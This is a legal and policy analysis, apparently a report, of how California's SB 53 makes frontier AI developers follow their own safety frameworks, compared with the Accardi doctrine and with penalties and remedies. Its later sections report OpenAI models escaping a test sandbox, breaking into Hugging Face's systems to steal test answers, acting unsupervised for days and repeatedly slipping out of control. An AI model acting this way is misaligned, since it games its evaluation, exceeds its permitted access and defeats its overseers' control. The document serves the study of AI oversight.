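- The manual did not bind the corporation. Its introduction disclaimed any intention to "confer any rights or privileges upon an employee" and allowed the corporation to change it at any time.
- The corporation had never meant the reviews to cover its most senior officers. The board had not reviewed its own president in this way either.
- The missing reviews had made no difference. The board let Wilkinson go because it disagreed with him about what his job was, and a performance review would not have settled that.

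His own conduct weakened his case. When the personnel office asked him to follow the manual in hiring staff, he had argued that it was neither a law nor a regulation. He had also written that he was "in no rush" for an annual review.

An ordinary AI developer would fail Green's test at both stages. Private founders set it up, its shareholders or trustees choose its board, and no legislature has given it power to make law for other people. SB 53 does not change this, because the duty to comply comes from the statute and the developer's framework supplies only the details. Someone who wants to enforce a framework has to rely on the statute, or perhaps on a contract or a claim that the developer made a misleading statement, rather than on *Accardi*.

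*Wilkinson* is a single trial court's decision, and other courts do not have to follow it. Its account of the doctrine's source is also disputable, because the Supreme Court has described *Accardi* as a matter of administrative rather than constitutional law. But a court that preferred the Supreme Court's description would have even less reason to apply the doctrine to a company that is not an administrative agency. Green also found it odd that Wilkinson used a theory that applies only to the government to demand a large sum of money, since the government is usually immune from such demands. Because he lost, she did not have to decide whether he could do so.

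### Who approves the rules

In all five settings, the body wrote at least some of the rules that others tried to hold it to, and something outside those rules made them enforceable. The settings differ in who can complain and in whether anyone else reviews the rules before they take effect.

| Body | Source of the duty | Who enforces it | Who examines the rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and FINRA | Section 19(g)(1) | The SEC | The SEC, for most important changes |
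| Pipeline operators | Federal safety regulations | PHMSA and some state regulators | Nobody outside the company, as a rule |
| Drug manufacturers | Federal manufacturing regulations | The FDA and the Justice Department | The company's own quality control unit |
| Private associations | Bylaws, treated much like a contract | Members, in court | Usually the members or the board |
| Legal Services Corporation | The Accardi doctrine | The person affected, in court | The public can comment on formal rules; nobody had to approve the manual |

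The exchanges are the least like AI developers, because they usually cannot rewrite an important rule just before it would inconvenience them, whereas a developer apparently can under SB 53. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC has 45 days after publishing a proposed rule change to approve it, reject it or begin proceedings to decide whether to reject it. The SEC can extend that period by up to 45 days, or for longer if the exchange agrees. Some routine changes take effect as soon as the exchange files them, but the SEC can suspend those within 60 days.

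Approval also changes the legal status of the rules. In *Credit Suisse First Boston v. Grunwald* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that arbitration rules written by FINRA's predecessor overrode conflicting California standards, because the SEC had approved them using authority from Congress. This gave a private body's rules a status close to that of federal law. No public official approves a developer's framework under SB 53, so the case for giving it that status is much weaker.

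A developer bound by SB 53 is most like a pipeline operator. Each writes a document on subjects the government has chosen, must follow it, and can revise it without asking permission. But the operator has less freedom, because its manual must meet federal minimum safety standards and PHMSA can order it to improve an inadequate manual. SB 53 gives no California agency the power to order improvements to a framework, however little the developer promises in it.

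The lack of approval may disadvantage developers in one way. Exchanges and FINRA are immune from damages because they regulate other people on the government's behalf under close supervision. A developer that tests its own models is checking its own products, as a drug company does. It could not easily claim that immunity if someone injured by one of its models found another legal basis for suing.

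## Which exceptions could a developer invoke

A developer accused of ignoring its safety framework might raise the same defences as agencies. It could argue that the passage was never binding, that it governed only internal procedure, that the breach harmed nobody, or that the text allowed an exception. SB 53 mentions none of these defences, and its good-faith exception, like New York's, protects only a developer's statements. A developer's best protection is therefore probably the wording of its framework, which it can choose.

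### Commitments, descriptions and aims

A broken promise may not count if it appears outside the developer's official framework under SB 53. OpenAI's official framework is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI also has an older and better-known policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the older one "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said that it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

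The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, criticises Anthropic for a similar arrangement. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the group, Gallagher writes that Anthropic's compliance framework is much thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the framework sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

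Even the right document contains several kinds of sentence. These passages come from OpenAI's SB 53 framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework as Gallagher quotes it, and Anthropic's voluntary policy:

- OpenAI will assess its framework "at least once every 12 months". This is a firm commitment with a date, like the EPA's deadline in *Sierra Club v. Leavitt*.
- If the remaining risk is too high, an OpenAI model "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". This is also a commitment, but OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable.
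- Google will carry out new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This is a commitment that takes effect only when Google judges that an update is important enough.
- At OpenAI, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This describes a current practice of running models in closed environments with limited outgoing connections.
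- OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This only gives the company permission, so it cannot break it.
- The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmaps are only aims, since the company calls them "not hard commitments".

The sentence about sandboxing is the hardest to classify. A developer could argue that it reports what the company does now and promises nothing. SB 53 partly supports this argument, because it requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches each subject. But it also requires developers to comply with that framework. If descriptions were not binding, a company could avoid the duty by writing "we test" instead of "we will test".

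A developer might also cite the *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* ruling on land use plans, but the Supreme Court was partly concerned there that judges would end up supervising an agency's daily work. An attorney general who seeks a penalty for a developer's past act or omission isn't asking a judge to supervise the company's daily work. The better view is that a definite statement of current practice binds the developer until it changes its framework, while a stated aim or permission does not.

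A general disclaimer at the front of the framework should not change this. An agency can use a disclaimer to show that it never meant to be bound by its manual, but a developer's duty comes from the statute and does not depend on what the developer meant. Vague wording protects a developer better. A developer whose framework says only that it "may" consult outside experts has described its approach to third parties, as California requires, without promising to consult anyone. New York's act requires the description to be "in detail", so a statement too vague to break might itself fail to meet that requirement.

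Whether a developer has broken a promise can depend on a judgment about when the promise applies, as Google's commitment shows. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that newer model. A score more than twice as high looks like a material increase in performance, but Google could answer that one reasoning test is weak evidence of catastrophic risk.

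### Missed internal approvals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and planned safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Suppose a developer with a similar procedure runs every test, but its executives release the model without waiting for the panel's recommendation.

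The developer could cite *American Farm Lines*, which lets an agency relax rules that exist for the orderly conduct of its business. The panel only gives advice, which the executives could have rejected. The developer could therefore argue that the approval step organises work inside the company and gives outsiders no protection beyond what the tests already provide.

SB 53 makes it difficult for a developer to dismiss its internal approval procedure as housekeeping. The ninth of the law's ten required subjects is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". By listing internal checks alongside testing and security, the legislature treated them as part of the protection. If a developer could dismiss its approval procedure as housekeeping, it could ignore one of the ten subjects entirely.

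The defence might fail even under agency law, because Justice Douglas said it does not cover rules that require officials to use their own judgment. Executives who may reject a safety panel's advice must still let the panel give it, which puts them in much the same position as the Attorney General in *Accardi*.

A housekeeping exception makes more sense for trivial departures, such as filing a test report under the wrong heading. SB 53 has no express exception for these either, but a judge could read a minor administrative detail as illustrative rather than binding, and an attorney general is unlikely to pursue such a small departure.

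### Breaches that harm nobody

A developer that skips a test can usually say that no harm resulted. In agency cases, a lack of prejudice often defeats the challenge, as it did Lopez's.

The developer can reasonably argue for the same rule. Some breaches have no effect, as when a company runs a test three days late and the model passes. Penalising such a company could make its staff worry more about paperwork than about risk. A court might also doubt that the legislature wanted to punish a mistake that made nobody less safe.

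However, courts use the prejudice rule to decide whether to undo a decision for the person challenging it. Under SB 53, the state brings the complaint, and it does not need to have been harmed. The text of the duty to comply doesn't require harm either. Similarly, the FDA can act against a drug manufacturer for ignoring its own procedures without having to prove that a pill was defective.

Requiring actual harm before penalizing a breach would defeat the purpose of a law about rare disasters. Suppose skipping a safeguard doubles the chance of a catastrophe from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. The breach is serious, but 99,998 times out of 100,000 the developer could truthfully report that no catastrophe followed, and in the other two cases a penalty would come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

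A court could ask instead whether the breach increased the risk, but the skipped test may have been the only way to find out, and the developer would hold most of the other evidence. It is simpler to treat the omission as a violation and consider its seriousness when setting the penalty.

### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

A developer that uses an exception written into its framework can say that it is complying with the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains such a clause for competition. If another company releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the other company has done, and it must meet three conditions:

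- OpenAI concludes that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause has a plausible rationale, since OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once criminals can get help from a rival's unprotected model. But the clause also makes OpenAI's promise depend on what its least careful competitor does. A critic could argue that, under SB 53, a developer should base its safeguards on assessments of its own models, not on what a rival has released.

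That objection probably fails, because the statute leaves the content of the framework to the developer. A judge would be more likely to accept the clause and hold the company to its conditions, just as an agency relying on an exception must show that the right official found that it applied. The public acknowledgement requirement is especially useful to outsiders, because they can easily check whether OpenAI made one. A company that quietly dropped a safeguard and mentioned a rival only after being accused would not meet that condition.

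OpenAI's SB 53 framework has no clause about competitors. To lower a safeguard because of a competitor, the company would have to either fit the decision within its general judgment of acceptable risk or amend the framework and publish a justification within 30 days.

An exception that is not in the text is much harder to defend. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. An agency that made up such an exception for one case would violate *Accardi*. Under SB 53, a developer would have to put the exception in its framework before relying on it.

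Discretion to decide whether a model is dangerous may protect developers more than any waiver. OpenAI makes this decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and a court would hesitate to substitute its own. Developers also have a reason to find that a model falls below a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. As in *Lyng*, wide discretion makes a rule hard to break, but the developer must at least show that it exercised its judgment.

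The last agency defence, that courts do not review some decisions at all, is of little use to a developer. *Heckler v. Chaney* protects an agency's choice not to enforce the law against somebody else. A developer deciding whether to follow its own framework is not enforcing the law against anyone, and the framework gives the court a standard to apply.

### What OpenAI had promised for GPT-5.3-Codex

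An early dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released in February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said this was the first model it was treating as "High" for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

The *Preparedness Framework* calls for several safeguards when a model is rated High for cybersecurity. For "large-scale internal deployment", one table entry reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These safeguards protect against a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put them in place.

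OpenAI replied that it did not need the safeguards. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and that the model had not shown such autonomy.

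OpenAI's best argument comes from the table's layout. The safeguards are listed under the heading "risk-specific", next to a column describing the risks they address. According to that column, a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A reader could conclude that a safeguard is necessary only when its particular risk is present. A model that cannot act alone for long would not present the risk of escape.

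The document's wording favors the Midas Project's reading over OpenAI's. The cybersecurity entry limits the requirement to large-scale internal use but does not mention autonomy, so the drafters knew how to add a condition and did not add that one. A second table covers long-range autonomy separately. If a model has it and also rates High in any area, OpenAI will require a report on safeguards against misalignment. The cybersecurity entry adds little to that rule on OpenAI's reading, but on the Midas Project's reading each has a purpose, because cybersecurity triggers the safeguards by itself and the other areas do so only together with autonomy.

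The third feature is a list of arguments OpenAI might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its point about autonomy in a formal review of the safeguards, with evidence, rather than using it as a reason to skip the review.

Outsiders mostly rejected OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Commentary written before anyone had a stake in the dispute is better evidence of how readers understood the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which examined the document when it first came out, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment. That conclusion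 supports the Midas Project's reading, but the word "probably" also supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was not perfectly clear.

### Whether the model was autonomous

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

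The evidence was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that the model did not complete any of the long, realistic attack scenarios. It repeatedly lost track of its plan or failed to adapt when an assumption proved wrong. But the model completed 80 per cent of OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, compared with about 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre also found that it made progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours.

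Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have treated the model as autonomous because it could not rule this out. OpenAI had used the same reasoning for cybersecurity. Caution supports treating the two alike, but the framework did not clearly require it, because long-range autonomy was only a "research category" for which OpenAI had not yet set measurable thresholds.

If the framework required safeguards for internal use, OpenAI could not easily have argued that its existing precautions were enough. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use.

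### If OpenAI were an agency

If a federal agency had written the *Preparedness Framework* as an internal manual and used GPT-5.3-Codex in the same way, a challenger would first have to show that the manual bound the agency. The word "require" supports the challenger, but the column heading uses the word "guidelines", and the safeguards protect the public rather than identifiable individuals. The Fourth Circuit would probably refuse to enforce the passage. The D.C. Circuit did enforce an ambiguous handbook in *Paul*, but it did so to avoid a constitutional problem that does not arise here.

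The challenger would have a stronger case if the agency had adopted the text as a regulation, because the regulation would bind the agency and the parties would argue only about its meaning. The agency would ask the court to give weight to its interpretation. That request would be weaker than usual, because the agency first explained its reading in the document that announced the model, and it admitted that the text could give a different impression.

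The housekeeping exception would not apply, because safeguards against a model that might escape control or sabotage research do far more than keep an office in order. The agency also could not use the clause about rivals, since it had not publicly announced that it was lowering its safeguards for that reason.

The agency would probably win because a challenger would struggle to show prejudice. The Midas Project complained about a missing precaution, not an injury caused by the model. A challenger could argue, as Montilla did, that nobody can know what a proper procedure would have revealed. But the courts that accept this argument have mostly limited it to cases involving fundamental rights, and a member of the public worried about a coding model would have trouble identifying such a right.

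### The same facts under SB 53

The result could be different under SB 53, at least if the law required OpenAI to follow the *Preparedness Framework* in February, as the accusation assumed. California would have to prove that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, that the framework required the safeguards, and that OpenAI did not have them. It would not have to prove that the framework was legally binding or that anyone had suffered harm.

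In its public defence, the company did not dispute the scale of internal use. Its engineers had used early versions of the model to find errors in its training and manage its release. The case would therefore depend mainly on what one entry in a table means.

A court would have less reason to accept OpenAI's interpretation than an agency's. Judges give weight to an agency's reading partly because the legislature has put the agency in charge of the subject, whereas OpenAI is a company the law regulates. OpenAI also wrote the sentence, and the duty to comply would mean little if an author could settle any ambiguity in its own favour after a release.

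OpenAI could reply that a state should not punish a company for breaking an unclear rule. Courts take that concern seriously when a law carries penalties, because people need fair warning of what it forbids. The argument is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself and could have clarified it before the release. The note in the system card would not fix the problem either, because in it OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions and left the published text unchanged. By the logic of *Arizona Grocery*, a later revision should apply only to later releases.

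The state would have the better case on the text alone, though not an overwhelming one. If a judge accepted OpenAI's interpretation, the state would have to show that the model had long-range autonomy or that OpenAI had not properly considered the question, which would be much harder given the results of the outside tests and the role of the Safety Advisory Group. The good-faith exception could protect the spokesperson's statement about compliance if it was reasonable, but it would not excuse missing safeguards.

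California's Attorney General had not publicly taken a side when the dispute began, and his office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By July the accusation had come up again in connection with a more serious incident. Nolan's article on that incident, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), describes the February claim and OpenAI's denial but reports no official decision.

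### A more autonomous model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had broken out of a closed test environment and then into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a security test they were taking. The models reportedly worked without human direction for days. OpenAI's February argument would not cover them, because they appeared to have both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

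Several experts went further and said that the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought so too but acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. One version of the test requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether these models had done that. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had reached that level.

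OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, but it continued some training and evaluation of Astra under stricter security rules. Whether this amounted to a halt depends on another ambiguous phrase. The promise lasts only "until we have specified" the necessary standards, so OpenAI could argue that it was free to continue once it had written them. A critic could answer that the framework separately requires safeguards to be in place while such a model is being developed.

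By then, however, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to keep that promise. The SB 53 framework that OpenAI had published in May defines the top level of cybersecurity risk in almost the same words as the older document but contains no instruction to halt development. It also omits the entry that the February dispute was about. A state suing over the July incident would have to rely on a more general passage, such as the sentence about sandboxing. OpenAI could answer that it did use a sandbox but the sandbox failed.

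Mowshowitz warned in February that enforcing California's SB 53 would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. The Supreme Court made much the same prediction about agencies in *Caceres*. The thinner documents that OpenAI and Anthropic now use for compliance are consistent with that prediction but don't prove it. OpenAI also designed its document to satisfy European rules, and Anthropic wrote its own before anyone had accused a company of breaking SB 53.

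## Which remedies could apply to a developer

When an agency breaks its own rule, a court usually cancels the decision and tells the agency to decide again. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" instead faces a civil penalty, paid to the state, of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Business and Professions Code section 22757.15). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

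The same limit applies if a developer fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, makes a prohibited misleading statement, or fails to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, or about seventeen and a half hours of sales. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under eleven minutes. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, which would have been 2 per cent of revenue at the threshold.

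### Counting violations

The size of a penalty also depends on how a court counts violations, which the penalty section does not explain. If a framework promises three safeguards whenever staff use a powerful model, and the developer runs two such models for thirty days without any of them, a court might count violations by safeguard, by model, by day, or by some combination of these.

| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue |
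|---|---|---|---|
| One failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Each model | 2 | $2 million | 0.4% |
| Each safeguard | 3 | $3 million | 0.6% |
| Each safeguard on each model | 6 | $6 million | 1.2% |
| Each day | 30 | $30 million | 6% |
| Each safeguard on each model, each day | 180 | $180 million | 36% |

The developer would argue that ignoring three promises in its framework is one failure, because the penalty is for failing to comply with the "framework", which is a single document. The state could reply that a company that had already broken one promise could then ignore all the others without paying a larger penalty.

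Counting violations by the day is the hardest to justify, because California's legislature specifies daily penalties when it wants them. For example, *Public Resources Code section 42488.3* sets a penalty of $1,000 per day for a first violation, rising to $5,000 per day for a third. Under a housing law summarised by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), local governments can owe between $10,000 and $50,000 per month for each violation.

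The state's antitrust law is closer to SB 53. It also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and Business and Professions Code section 16755.1 directs the court to consider both the number of violations and how long the misconduct lasted. A long violation can therefore justify a larger penalty without being counted as many violations. A court could likewise treat duration as part of "severity" under SB 53, but the penalty could not exceed $1 million per violation.

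Counting by model has more support in SB 53, which requires a separate report for each new model. A developer also decides separately whether each model is ready for release. In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the state could claim a violation for each model released without a promised assessment. It might claim two per model, because a missing assessment could both violate OpenAI's framework and leave a required report incomplete, but a judge might well refuse to penalise the same omission twice.

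### Orders to do more than pay

SB 53 does not expressly let a court order a developer to follow its own framework. But whistleblowers who sue under the same law can obtain injunctions and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog. A developer could argue from this difference that the legislature deliberately chose penalties, not injunctions, as the remedy for violating a framework.

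The state's best basis for seeking an injunction is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that violates another statute can count as unlawful, so a breach of SB 53 might qualify. The developer would reply that this evades the limits in SB 53, but SB 53 restricts only who may sue for its civil penalty, and remedies under the Unfair Competition Law normally add to those in other statutes. The state's argument seems stronger, though no court appears to have decided the point.

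The Unfair Competition Law also carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so it would take at least 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. A developer could reach that number because California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled.

Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their AI systems. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the organisations want to halt further development. A judge would find it much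 easier to order a company to carry out one test it had already promised than to order that halt.

### Withdrawing a model

The closest equivalent of vacatur would be a court order requiring the developer to stop offering a model. A court could not simply cancel the decision to release the model, because California does not license models and the decision therefore has no legal effect. SB 53 does not provide for such an order, so the state would need to rely on another law.

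A judge considering whether to order a developer to withdraw a model would probably weigh the seriousness of the breach against the disruption withdrawal would cause, much as the D.C. Circuit does when deciding whether to leave a flawed agency decision in force. Businesses that did nothing wrong may have built their products on the model. Withdrawal would be easier to justify if the developer had left out a safeguard against a serious danger than if it had finished a report late.

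Withdrawing a model also achieves less once people have used it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access quickly. But it cannot recover the code or dangerous instructions that users have already obtained, and other developers may have trained their own models on the withdrawn model's answers.

If a developer has published a model's weights, a court can order it to stop distributing them. The order would not bind strangers who already have copies, so they could keep running the model. In *Martinez-Andino*, the judge could at least order the government to bring a deported man back, but nobody can reliably recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

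Even an unreleased model can have lasting effects, because a developer may use it to help build the next one. Shutting down the first model would not remove whatever it had contributed to the second.

An order would therefore do far more good before release than after it, but the state may not learn of the breach in time. The developer may not publish its report on a new model until the day of release, and it normally sends the state summaries of its internal-use assessments only every three months.

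### Completing a skipped assessment

The equivalent of remand would be an order requiring a developer to complete a skipped risk assessment before releasing the model more widely. SB 53 does not authorise such an order, but a court could issue one as an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.

Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for something similar after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In a letter on August 3, they asked the company to stop certain internal tests of its models' hacking ability until it showed it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter did not legally compel OpenAI to stop the tests.

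The people doing a late assessment know that the company has already released the model and is earning money from it, so they have a reason to conclude that it is safe. In *Accardi*, the Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem by requiring any new hearing to take place before a Board that disregarded the Attorney General's list. A court could ask an outside evaluator to carry out or check the assessment, much as the New York Stock Exchange agreed to hire an independent consultant in an earlier settlement.

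Some safeguards cannot be carried out afterward. If a developer promised to monitor a model's actions while its staff used it but failed to do so, the developer can only search whatever records it kept. Testing the model later would not reveal what it did during that period.

### Ordering a promised test

A developer might also neglect an annual review or a regular test that its framework promises, in which case there may be no release to stop. For an agency, the remedy would be an order to act, as in the Sierra Club's suit over a deadline the EPA had missed.

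The Supreme Court's standard in the *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* case offers a sensible limit on such orders, although it does not govern private companies. A judge can easily check whether a developer has run a named test by a given date, but an order to maintain "robust monitoring" would draw the judge into continuing disputes over staff, software and how much monitoring is enough.

SB 53 provides only a penalty, but paying it does not release the developer from its duty to comply. If the developer still refused to run the test, the Attorney General could sue again and argue that the continued refusal was a new violation. The prospect of repeated penalties might persuade the developer to run the test, especially if the court accepted that a new violation began each time a test fell due.

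The state can also ask for more in a settlement than a judge could impose under SB 53. A company might agree to outside tests or a delayed release to end a lawsuit. Its willingness would depend partly on what it expected to lose at trial, so low maximum penalties would weaken the state's position.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that this duty did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, even though OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 actions in the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state took the same view.

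Most categories of incident require actual harm. Losing control of a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly's analysis shows that lawmakers narrowed some categories this way while considering the bill. The intrusion compromised another company's computers, but nobody reported any injuries.

One category, which does not require an injury, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and so reveals a much greater catastrophic risk. But it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and this exception may cover the escape by OpenAI's models because it happened during a safety test.

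The state could have read this exception more narrowly. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not asked them to leave the test environment, so the evaluation was arguably not designed to elicit an escape. The state would still have had to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, and not merely exploited a flaw in its software.

The duty to report incidents is separate from the duty to follow the framework. If a developer breaks a promise about security and an incident results, the state could seek a penalty for the broken promise even if the developer did not have to report the incident.

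### The California investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the intrusion in September 2026. On September 30 his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, an order to hand over information, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Alabama had announced its own subpoena in August.

The California investigation did not depend on the reporting rule. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta's statement that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. His office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more generally. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations affected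 by its models' misbehaviour.

California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a statute on public nuisances, which are conditions that harm or endanger the community at large. The front page does not cite SB 53, although a violation of SB 53 could form part of a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

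In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges, much as Accardi did, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he does not have to prove that those policies were binding. He can use them as evidence that the company misled people when it assured them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. This approach could apply to voluntary policies that a developer has kept out of its SB 53 framework. However, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading or its conduct unfair, which is harder than proving that the company skipped a promised step.

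The state also wants abatement, an order to remove the danger. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to make OpenAI stop testing models in such risky ways. To justify an order about future conduct, the state needs evidence that the danger continues. It points to OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that the company lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the office claims OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

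Accardi lost in 1955 because the government held most of the evidence, and the lawsuit already faces the same problem with OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and would not describe every incident it knew about. OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

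### The 2025 agreement with OpenAI

California may also have remedies specific to OpenAI, because Bonta's office investigated the company's 2025 restructuring and negotiated concessions. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said that these would ensure "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

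If OpenAI released a model without that review, the state could ask a court to enforce the agreement by making the company submit the model to the committee. OpenAI would then have to let the committee reach its own judgment, much as the Attorney General had to let the Board reach its own in Accardi's case. The agreement's terms would determine whether a court could also suspend the release in the meantime.

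The agreement is easier to enforce than a general promise of safety because a court can tell whether the committee met and reviewed a model. But it does not bind other developers. California obtained the agreement because OpenAI wanted approval for its restructuring, and the state may never have the same leverage over a company that does not need its approval.

### Stronger remedies and weaker promises

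A $1 million penalty could be cheaper than keeping a promise. Suppose delaying a release for a week to finish a test would cost a developer $5 million in profit, and the developer expects a 50% chance that the state will catch it if it skips the test. A single violation would then cost it at most $500,000 in penalties on average. If money were the only consideration, the developer would skip the test unless the penalty was above $10 million, the maximum in the original bill.

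Companies have other reasons to comply. A public lawsuit can damage a developer's reputation and force it to hand over embarrassing records. But these consequences also depend on someone discovering the breach, and they may matter least to a company that thinks it is in a close race with its rivals.

Higher penalties could also make developers promise less. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own commitments, so each additional commitment is another way to violate the law. A developer that completes nine of ten promised tests may owe a penalty, while a rival that promises only two and completes both owes nothing. Stevens had the same concern about agency rules in *Caceres* when he refused to exclude the tax investigators' recordings.

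Some evidence suggests that developers are backing away from strict promises. KQED cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if certain dangers approached. Fear of penalties was probably not the main cause, since California's maximum penalty is small for companies of that size and Anthropic attributed its own change to competition.

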